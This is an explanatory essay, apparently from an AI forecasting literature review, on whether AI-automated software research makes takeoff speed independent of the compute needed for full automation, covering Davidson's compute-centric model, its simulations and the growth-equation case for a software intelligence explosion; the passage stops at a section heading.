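# Whether AI-driven software progress decouples takeoff speed from the compute requirement for full automation

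## Takeoff speed, compute requirements and software progress

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human intellectual work to doing all of it, and then to far surpassing the best people at it. Forecasters disagree about when this period will come ("timelines") and how long it will last ("takeoff speed"). Both depend on computation, because developers have made AI more capable in large part by using more computation to train it. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

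With 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do every cognitive task might take 10^31 FLOP, or it might take 10^36 FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much. Developers would succeed early in the first case but might need another decade or more in the second. The question is whether takeoff must also be slow in the second case.

A higher compute requirement for full automation would seem to mean a slower takeoff, since whatever delays full automation could also prolong the last stage of progress towards it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated AI progress with training requirements centred on a low and a high figure. The low figure gave a median arrival of full automation around 2034 after a takeoff of 1.7 years, and the high one gave a median arrival around 2043 after a takeoff of 2.9 years. The main reason to doubt the link is that AI can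 do AI research. AI that improves its own software becomes a better researcher and can then improve the software further. If this feedback is strong enough, takeoff could be fast whether the compute requirement is low or high.

### Measuring the distance to full automation

Full automation is the point at which AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals. Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it, so even a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks. Full automation of AI research is a narrower milestone and may well come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research is mostly digital work with many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

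The compute requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train AI capable of full automation, using a fixed level of algorithms. If the algorithms weren't fixed, the requirement would shrink every year as better ones achieved the same result with fewer operations, which would make it a poor measure. Davidson fixes them at 2020 levels and imagines giving that year's experts an enormous amount of compute, plus two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The requirement is the amount they would have needed to succeed. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 FLOP, with great uncertainty in both directions. The definition applies only if some amount would have been enough, meaning that full automation does not require a wholly new kind of AI.

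Developers approach the requirement by raising effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For the largest training run, it is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If a developer doubles its budget, buys chips that deliver twice as many operations per dollar, and finds algorithms that need half as many operations for the same result, its physical compute rises fourfold and its effective compute rises eightfold. Similarly, a requirement of 10^36 operations with 2020 software can be met with 10^33 operations if software becomes a thousand times more efficient.

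Software has contributed much to recent growth, though how much is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic training measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The other estimates it collects range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to 10-fold a year for everything that goes into a finished system. The paper puts growth in the total supply of AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year.

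The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute full automation needs than the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, so if full automation needs effective compute of 10^36, AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32. The evidence for this figure is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and measured intelligence in humans suggest about two. Davidson treats anything from one to eight as plausible. Crossing the gap takes roughly its width divided by the growth rate of effective compute, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years if effective compute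 grows by one order of magnitude a year.

### Two periods that share one name

Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed arises because people use "takeoff" for two different periods. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues uses of the term, opens with the complaint that people who argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often mean something quite different from what their listeners assume.

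Takeoff before full automation runs from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The starting point is arbitrary, but Davidson rejects 5% because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. Automating 20% of cognitive work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. AI can automate a task only if it is able to do the task and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people who do it now.

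Takeoff after full automation is the period from full automation to AI far beyond the best humans, which many writers call superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* traces this older usage of "takeoff" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and notes that both endpoints are hard to define precisely. Forecasters who use a weaker definition of human-level AI date the start of takeoff earlier, and so forecast a longer takeoff. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, likewise reserves "takeoff" for what follows a superhuman AI researcher. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a longer period in a single model, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

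Whether takeoff seems fast or gradual can depend on which period is measured. Davidson's best guess was that takeoff would last about three years before full automation and less than one year after it. Davidson calls the second period, from full automation to superintelligence, extremely short, but someone who cares about the warning time between economically important AI and full automation might find three years fairly gradual.

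The compute requirement also affects the periods before and after full automation differently. The effective compute gap is a definite distance to full automation, but the distance after that is much vaguer, because nobody has a settled figure for how much effective compute separates human-level AI from AI far beyond the best humans.

### The software loop and its growth equation

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean nearly everything in AI development other than raw hardware, including the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good data, and the "scaffolding", which is the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work in a team. Human researchers have made most of the improvements in all of these. In the software loop, AI takes over that work, and no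 step requires building new chips. AI researchers find a better training method, and the same chips then yield a more capable system or run more copies of the old one. Either way, the research workforce grows and looks for the next improvement.

The loop could be quick because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware progress, which has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. A partial form of the loop already exists. They cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. However, people still direct most of that work, and a loop can exist without accelerating.

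To tell a loop that speeds up from one that peters out, researchers borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls 700-fold, A rises 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A increases. E is research effort, measured as the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good and fast they are. The two Greek letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

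The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some teams pursue the same idea and others must wait for one another's results. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect", a term Ord (2026) also uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

The exponent β (beta) captures the fact that ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role plainer:

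growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Later gains in software quality take more effort. Each time quality doubles, the same research effort yields a growth rate lower by a factor of 2^β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of gains that researchers can make only once, such as deleting duplicated text from training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

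The research effort needed to sustain a given rate of software progress depends on both exponents. With the illustrative values λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a company must quadruple its research effort after software quality doubles to keep the same growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, it needs only about 1.4 times the effort.

As long as people do the research, research effort E depends on hiring, and a company that stops hiring slows down. Once AI research is fully automated, E becomes, in Ord's formulation, the compute devoted to running AI researchers multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it. With a fixed stock of chips, E then rises in proportion to A. Better software now raises the growth rate through E and lowers it through β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

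The assumption that better software yields proportionally more research effort is less certain than the algebra suggests. It works well for improvements in running efficiency, since halving the compute that each AI researcher uses doubles the number a company can run. Improvements in training efficiency instead make each AI researcher more capable, and Chan and colleagues concede that converting capability into headcount one for one is questionable. Tadepalli objects to measuring the two on a single scale, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. This version can describe a feedback loop before full automation, while people still do part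 of the research.

### What it would mean for speed to decouple from the requirement

The growth equation does not include the compute requirement. The requirement helps determine when AI can take over research, and so when E begins to rise with A, but the speed of progress after that depends on λ, β and the amount of research effort available. This is the simplest reason to think the software loop could break the link between a late arrival and a slow takeoff.

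Strong decoupling would mean that takeoff speed does not depend on the compute requirement for full automation. If the requirement rose from 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP and nothing else changed, full automation would come later but takeoff would last just as long. By then, however, the world would have had more years to build chips and use up easy ideas, and both could change how the software feedback loop behaves once it starts. Strong decoupling holds only if these effects are absent or cancel out.

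Under weak decoupling, the compute requirement still affects takeoff speed but is no longer the most influential input. Davidson ranked the inputs to the 2023 model by their influence on takeoff speed and put the compute requirement first, followed by the effective compute gap, the penalty for running research in parallel, and the returns to software research. If raising the requirement 100,000-fold lengthened takeoff from eight months to a year, while plausible changes in the returns to software research lengthened it from months to decades, the requirement would have some effect on takeoff speed but would be a poor guide to it.

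Both definitions concern the compute requirement, not the date of full automation, which can be late for other reasons. Low returns to research, for example, would both delay full automation and slow takeoff, whatever the compute requirement. Planned Obsolescence says that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect full automation to arrive later. That could remain true even under strong decoupling. But in Davidson's model, widening the effective compute gap while keeping the requirement fixed makes takeoff slower and full automation earlier, because AI good enough to help with research appears sooner.

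Decoupling might also hold in only one of two periods, before or after full automation. Before full automation, human researchers, larger budgets and new chips still supply part of the progress, so the software feedback loop only partly determines the pace. After full automation, AI can do all the research and the loop has its best chance of determining the pace alone, though it must do so without much new hardware. Planned Obsolescence describes a "slow" view on which the feedback becomes powerful only once AI has also automated the physical side of its own production. On that view, the move from automated science to an unrecognisable world takes years, while on the "fast" view vastly superhuman AI arrives within months.

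## The case that a low compute requirement drives both early arrival and fast takeoff

The most detailed case for tying takeoff speed to the compute requirement rests on the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that Davidson designed for the 2023 study. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the research organisation wrote the code, ran the simulations and put a version online where readers can enter their own assumptions. The model extends an older forecasting method, which estimates how much computation human-level AI needs and when developers will have that much. It builds directly on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain and other biological systems as guides to the amount. Davidson raised Cotra's median requirement tenfold, because full automation is a higher bar than the "transformative AI" that Cotra was forecasting,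 and then added AI's contribution to its own development. Later data have made the model's dates obsolete, but they matter here mainly for how they move together with takeoff speed.

### Distance divided by speed

At its simplest, the model divides a distance, the effective compute gap, by a speed, the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. That speed is the sum of three growth rates:

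takeoff time = effective compute gap / (growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending)

The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the same study, works through an example in which the weaker AI needs 10^30 FLOP and full automation needs 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows by 30% a year, FLOP per dollar by 40% and software efficiency by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110%, which triples effective compute every year. At that rate, takeoff lasts about 13 years.

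Davidson then estimated more realistic speeds, at first leaving out any help from AI. The estimates apply after "wake-up", when investors and others realise how much AI could be worth. The model places wake-up at the point where AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, world spending on computation doubles about every three years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years to begin with, and software efficiency about every 2.2 years. Davidson estimates that these trends together raise effective compute by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

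Developers can also speed up growth temporarily by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for the largest training run. That share is small, and a developer can raise it much faster than anyone can build chip factories. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising, and growth falls back to 0.4 once the share reaches its ceiling.

Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and the share can rise tenfold. The rising share covers one order of magnitude and the slower trends must cover the other three, which takes about eight years. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, progress continues at the faster rate across almost all of it and takeoff takes two to three years. Halving the gap in orders of magnitude therefore cuts the time by about two-thirds.

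### Why an easier target shortens takeoff

A low compute requirement shortens takeoff, whose length is the gap to be crossed divided by the average speed of crossing it. A low requirement limits the gap, which cannot be wider than the full distance between the AI of the day and full automation. It also raises the average speed, because takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips.

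The table separates the two effects. Davidson worked out the middle column, and the other two follow from the same growth rates.

| Effective compute gap | Chip share cannot rise | Chip share can rise tenfold | Chip share can rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude | 10 years | about 8 years | about 6 years |
| Two orders of magnitude | 5 years | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years |

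Takeoff lasts more than three times as long with a wide gap and an exhausted chip share as with a narrow gap and an unused one. This calculation does not include any research done by AI.

The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if full automation needed 10^36, the gap could be no wider than about 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson reduced this limit to nine, judging that even AI trained with 10^27 FLOP of effective compute could not do 20% of cognitive tasks. If full automation needed only 10^31, the same reasoning would leave a gap of at most four. The gap could be somewhat wider than that, since the *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that a lower requirement for full automation should also lower the estimate of what 20% of tasks would need.

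A low requirement rules out a wide gap between the thresholds for automating 20% and 100% of tasks, but a high requirement is compatible with a wide or a narrow one. Which is more likely depends on why the requirement is high. If every cognitive task is harder for AI than it looks, both thresholds rise and the gap may not change. If a few tasks at the end are exceptionally hard, only the upper threshold rises and the gap widens.

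Davidson gives an example of the second possibility. AI might learn many tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds, but others, such as running a long project, might require training on feedback that takes weeks. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, so a need for such training would both raise the requirement and widen the gap. But companies may find it impractical to hand over part of a job until AI can do nearly all of it, which would keep the gap narrow even if the requirement were very high.

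The evidence on the size of the gap is inconclusive. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of Davidson's draft, rates the weakness of this evidence as a severe problem. AI had already passed the best human players in some games while barely starting on other kinds of work, so progress within one game or test reveals little about the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. The reviewer also argued that comparisons of brain size give only a minimum for the gap. When several methods each give a minimum, it makes sense to use the largest, but Davidson had in effect averaged them. A wider gap would slow takeoff and also rule out the lowest compute requirements. Davidson notes that someone who expects a slow takeoff could reverse the argument in this way and use the gap to set a minimum for the requirement.

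The argument from chip share is easier to accept because a share has a ceiling. In the model, the largest training run reaches about 10% of the world's computation a few years after wake-up. A developer that starts takeoff at 0.1% can multiply its training compute a hundredfold with existing chips, but one that starts at 5% can only double it. When the study appeared, Davidson thought the share could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, and expected that to shrink to one or two by 2030.

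This effect depends on when the investment boom comes as well as on the compute requirement. Even if the requirement is fairly low, developers who raise the share before takeoff begins, when AI can do 20% of tasks, have less room to raise it during takeoff, so full automation arrives earlier but the final stretch is slower. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the model to general readers in 2023, said the model's wake-up date of around 2034 already looked far too late, though funding was still far from a wartime scale.

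### What automation adds

The full model replaces these fixed growth rates with a simulation. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, which tasks AI can do, and whether there are enough chips to run it on them. Automating more tasks raises economic output and speeds up research on software and chips. Better software, better chips and larger budgets then increase the effective compute available at the next step.

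The size of the boost comes from a standard economic model of automation. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles research output. AI can also do far more of the automated work than people ever did. Davidson guessed that this could raise output by up to a further four times before the tasks still left to people held everything up. More generally, when AI automates a share x of tasks, research output rises by a factor between

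1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The upper figures come from cubing the lower ones. The exponent of 3 reflects a guess about how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest, and Davidson calls the evidence for it only weakly relevant.

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. In the median results, software efficiency was doubling every 2.4 years when full automation was five years away. With two years to go it was doubling every 1.2 years, and with one year to go about every ten weeks.

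With a gap of four orders of magnitude, modelling human investment in more detail lengthened takeoff from eight years to about 12. Adding automation then cut it to about five. Davidson estimated that automation shortened takeoff about 2.5-fold overall.

In this formula the boost depends on the share of tasks that AI has automated, so a higher compute requirement delays the boost without making it smaller. Automation also shortens the delay, as three of Davidson's single-scenario runs show. A requirement of about 10^33 FLOP with a gap of three orders of magnitude gave full automation in 2038. A requirement of 10^36 with a gap of four gave 2044, and 10^39 with a gap of six gave 2050. Cotra's method, which left out AI's help with research, gave 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same requirements, even though its milestone was somewhat easier. A millionfold increase in the requirement thus added 12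 years in Davidson's model and 19 in Cotra's. The delay was shorter in Davidson's model partly because the wider gaps let AI contribute to research long before it could do everything.

### Two sets of simulations

Since nobody knows the inputs with any confidence, Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from between a conservative and an aggressive value. Davidson then repeated the analysis for readers who thought the compute requirement was too high, lowering its median from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP. The takeoff figures in the table are based only on simulations that reached full automation by 2100. "Research tasks" means research on both AI software and chips.

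| | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Takeoff in the whole economy, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff in the whole economy, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff in the whole economy, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
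| Takeoff in research tasks, 10th percentile | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff in research tasks, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Takeoff in research tasks, 90th percentile | 14.6 years | 9.1 years |

For the economy as a whole, the lower requirement brought the median date forward by almost ten years and shortened the median takeoff by about 40%, as expected from the argument.

The effect on research tasks was much weaker. Cutting the requirement 100,000-fold shortened the median by only about seven months, or 14%. The fastest simulations didn't get faster. The 20th percentile was 2.2 years in both sets, and the 10th percentile was marginally longer with the lower requirement. Nearly all the difference was in the slow simulations, where the 90th percentile fell by more than five years. This is consistent with a low requirement ruling out the slowest takeoffs but doing little to shorten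 those that would be fast anyway.

Takeoff lasts longer in research tasks than in the economy because it starts earlier. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for the higher requirement, the median year across simulations for automating 20% of research tasks was 2036.7, more than a year before the same milestone for the whole economy. The two 100% milestones were only months apart, at 2042.9 and 2043.3. The same page gives mean takeoff times of 5.1 years for the economy and 6.5 for research, well above the medians because takeoff lasts decades in a minority of simulations.

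The economic figures would matter more to someone preparing for job losses, but the research figures are more relevant to whether a software loop breaks the link between the compute requirement and takeoff speed, because they measure how quickly AI takes over its own development. The model's research figures support that link only modestly.

Some of the link also comes from how Davidson set up the simulations. The sampling tended to pair a high requirement with a wide gap, and a low requirement with fast growth in investment. Both assumptions are reasonable, but Davidson suspected that the correlations between inputs were too strong. The procedure also threw out any draw in which existing AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. That reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which alone shortened takeoff from about five years to about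 four. The possibility that research is easier to automate than other work accounts for the remaining reduction to about three years.

The code calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from just two numbers, the requirement and the gap. If the final tasks are a thousand times harder than expected but the threshold for 20% of tasks stays the same, the code lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks by a factor of about ten, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years sooner. There is no obvious reason why harder final tasks should make the early ones easier, so the model is a poor guide to cases in which the difficulty is concentrated in the final tasks. Those are the cases in which a high requirement should slow takeoff most.

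### How much the requirement matters next to other inputs

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement came first and the returns to software research fourth, followed by how easily research can be automated compared with other work, how strong a bottleneck unautomated tasks create, and how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

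This kind of ranking reflects how uncertain each input is as well as how much it matters. The estimate of the compute requirement could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so varying it across its whole range has a large effect. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* adds that changing one input at a time can mislead if that input's effect depends on the values of the others, and the reviewer asked for tests that changed inputs in pairs. This matters for the software loop because its strength depends on several inputs at once. High returns to software research do little for takeoff speed if extra researchers mostly hinder one another, but they could do a great deal if thousands of AI researchers can work in parallel.

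Astral Codex Ten changed the inputs in the online version and found that the compute requirement easily shifted the date of full automation. The steep rise in software and hardware progress around that date was much harder to remove. It disappeared when research could hardly be done in parallel, or when Davidson's whole set of conservative values replaced the best guesses. So even in the model that best supports the link, the requirement affected when progress surged more than whether it did.

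### How the forecasts moved

AI Futures Project reports that the model predicted full automation in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the same model gave median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model built on the same approach, gave 2034.

Part of the change came from faster growth and part from a lower estimate of the requirement. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but by early 2025 about 12-fold fitted the data better. AI systems in 2024 could also do a small part of AI research, which was hard to reconcile with a requirement as high as 10^36 FLOP. With faster growth and a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the model gave full automation around 2030 and a takeoff of two to three years, compared with four under the original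 settings. Both changes were in the direction the link implies, but full automation moved about ten years earlier while takeoff shortened by only one or two years. Faster growth would have shortened takeoff even if the requirement had stayed the same, so the revision is weak evidence about the requirement's own effect.

The compute requirement has become less central to forecasting. AI Futures Project now infers the requirement from trends in AI performance on coding tasks, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

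### What the model leaves out

The model covers computation and research but not the supply of training data or of simulated environments where AI practises tasks. It assumes that companies deploy each new system without delay, that people whose tasks AI has taken over move at once to other useful work, and that progress is smooth, with no new kind of AI. Davidson thought most of these omissions made the simulated takeoffs too fast, by about 30% on average, but he gave roughly a 6% chance to a sudden jump in ability near the human level.

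After allowing for all this, Davidson kept his median of three years for takeoff in the whole economy but widened the range around it, giving a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. His median for research tasks was five years.

These omissions affect the link between the compute requirement and takeoff speed as well as the forecast. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could close a wide gap in months and make takeoff fast despite a high requirement, while a shortage of data could slow the last stretch even if the requirement were low. In either case, something other than compute would determine takeoff speed, so the requirement would predict it less well than the simulations suggest.

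The requirement is also less fixed than in the model's basic version, because developers can partly replace training compute with compute used to run the system. An AI system that produces many answers and picks the best can match one that had far more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that this substitution could lower the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it made the best-guess date about five years earlier. There is more room for substitution when the requirement is high, because a developer with enough compute for an enormous training run can also run a great many AI workers.

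*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raises a doubt about the formula for effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by software efficiency and so implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The reviewer pointed to measurements showing that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older language model design it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, an estimate made at the smaller scale would understate the transformer's benefit about 150-fold, and several such advances would multiply the error. Software progress would then shrink a high requirement by a larger factor than a low one, so the two would be met closer together in time than their difference in FLOP suggests.

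## The case that a software feedback loop makes takeoff fast at any arrival date

In the Full Takeoff Model, research by AI is one source of progress alongside growing budgets and better chips. Eth and Davidson consider this source alone. They suppose that AI has just become able to do all AI research, hold the amount of computing hardware constant, and ask whether better software could still make AI progress accelerate. They conclude that it plausibly could, and that the first AI to take over the research might then produce far more advanced AI within months. They call this a "software intelligence explosion". The compute requirement plays almost no part in the argument. If it is sound, takeoff could be as fast after full automation in 2050 as after full automation in 2030.

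### The jump in research effort

The first step in the argument is that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once a developer finishes training, it can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

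That number grows with the size of the training run. DeepMind found in 2022 that developers should split extra training compute equally between a larger model and more data. A developer with 100 times as much compute should therefore train a model ten times larger, which takes ten times as much compute to run. With 100 times the chips, the developer can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expect this trend to provide the equivalent of millions of top researchers by the time AI can do all AI research. Chan and colleagues give a similar figure for a single leading developer, and note that leading developers now employ only thousands of human researchers.

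A high compute requirement might even speed up takeoff once it is met. If developers meet it mainly by buying more chips, they will have more chips to run AI researchers on.

The first automated researchers could also be much less productive than these numbers imply. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that AI might at first have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human work. They doubt this would be true for every task, because AI that can barely do the hardest research tasks will probably be far better than people at many of the others.

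Adding researchers could speed up progress a lot, though not in proportion to their number. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months when they wrote, would double every one or two months after full automation of AI research. They use one month as an illustrative figure when they also count improvements in what AI can do.

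This initial speed-up happens only once. Afterwards progress could keep its new pace, slow down or accelerate further.

### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson explain the difference with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

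Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write, and the third takes 18, which four researchers need four and a half months to write. Research is getting harder faster than the workforce is growing, so progress keeps slowing down. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers instead. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Progress speeds up even though every doubling is harder than the last. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the previous one.

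The growth equation, in which λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly ideas become harder to find, turns this into a general condition. Once AI does all the research, effort is the compute C that runs AI researchers multiplied by software quality A, which gives

growth rate of A ∝ (C × A)^λ / A^β = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, C^λ is a constant, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is 1, software doubles at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

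Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling is 29% shorter than the last. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2 but each doubling is only 7% shorter.

Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's study, gives human population as an earlier example of this kind of feedback in its research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). More people grew more food and also found better ways to farm, which let the population grow further. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, then another 660 years to reach 800 million and another 140 to reach 1.6 billion. The next two doublings took 60 and 40 years. Forethought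 stresses that acceleration like this is always temporary, because returns eventually fall as a system approaches some limit.

Automated researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. According to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's rate within about a year and a half. That range spans the central estimates of r from historical data on three areas of AI research.

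Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality becomes infinite in a finite time if r stays above 1. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this. An equation can describe the early part of a process well and then fail, as exponential growth does when a population runs out of room. If the limits to software are far away, software could improve enormously before the equation fails, even if it fails soon.

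Ord also points out that the derivation describes chips running more and more AI researchers, without the researchers becoming more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably do both. However, greater capability alone cannot sustain the loop in Tadepalli's model, where AI that learns to do more research tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly.

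### Why the compute requirement seems to drop out

The compute requirement affects the starting values of C and A, the chips and software that exist when AI takes over research, but not the exponent λ − β. If a world with a low requirement and one with a high requirement have the same λ and β, and software in both takes a month to double when AI first takes over research, progress from then on is identical.

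The two links in Davidson's 2023 model, the effective compute gap and the room to raise the largest training run's share of chips, don't matter for this argument. Developers have already crossed the gap by the time AI can do everything, and the software loop does not need a larger share of chips.

The starting pace, which is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), could still differ between the two worlds. The world with the higher requirement would probably have more chips and better software when automation arrived, and the extra chips would make its takeoff faster. The exponent could differ too. Eth and Davidson think r is more likely to have fallen below 1 if full automation of AI research comes later, because researchers will have used up more of the available improvements. They therefore consider a software intelligence explosion more likely if automation arrives early. Their argument supports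 weak decoupling better than strong decoupling, since the requirement may still affect takeoff speed through the remaining room for better software, rather than through the distance to full automation.

### Fast takeoff with low returns

To see how much depends on r, suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality after full automation of AI research takes one month. Twenty doublings multiply software quality by about a million.

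With a λ of 0.6, r is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The twentieth takes eight days, and all twenty together take about 11 months. With a λ of 0.4, r is 0.8, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The twentieth takes almost four months, and all twenty together take about 42 months. This small drop in λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel, makes takeoff nearly four times as long.

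But 42 months may still be fast compared with recent progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. At that pace, twenty doublings would take five years. A takeoff whose first doubling takes one month starts at three times that pace, and it finishes sooner even though progress slows throughout.

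The effect is stronger when the initial speed-up is larger. The table shows how long twenty doublings take with β = 0.5, using the same calculation with Davidson and Houlden's low, median and high values for the initial speed-up.

| Initial speed-up | First doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 46 days | 17 months | 30 months | 63 months |
| 8 times | 11 days | 4 months | 7.5 months | 16 months |
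| 32 times | 3 days | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |

With an eightfold initial speed-up and r = 0.8, the pace of progress falls to a quarter of its initial value by the end, which is still twice as fast as before automation. With a 32-fold speed-up, software doubles twenty times in four months despite ever-steeper diminishing returns, less than a quarter of the time it takes with a twofold speed-up and r = 1.2. So r below 1 rules out acceleration, but it rules out a fast takeoff only if the initial speed-up is small or takeoff requires many doublings.

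Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an example that leaves out duplicated work (λ = 1), which makes both acceleration and deceleration sharper. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. By their rough comparison, even a fizzle could therefore match about a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including more and better chips. This progress would come when AI could already do all AI research. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

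### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

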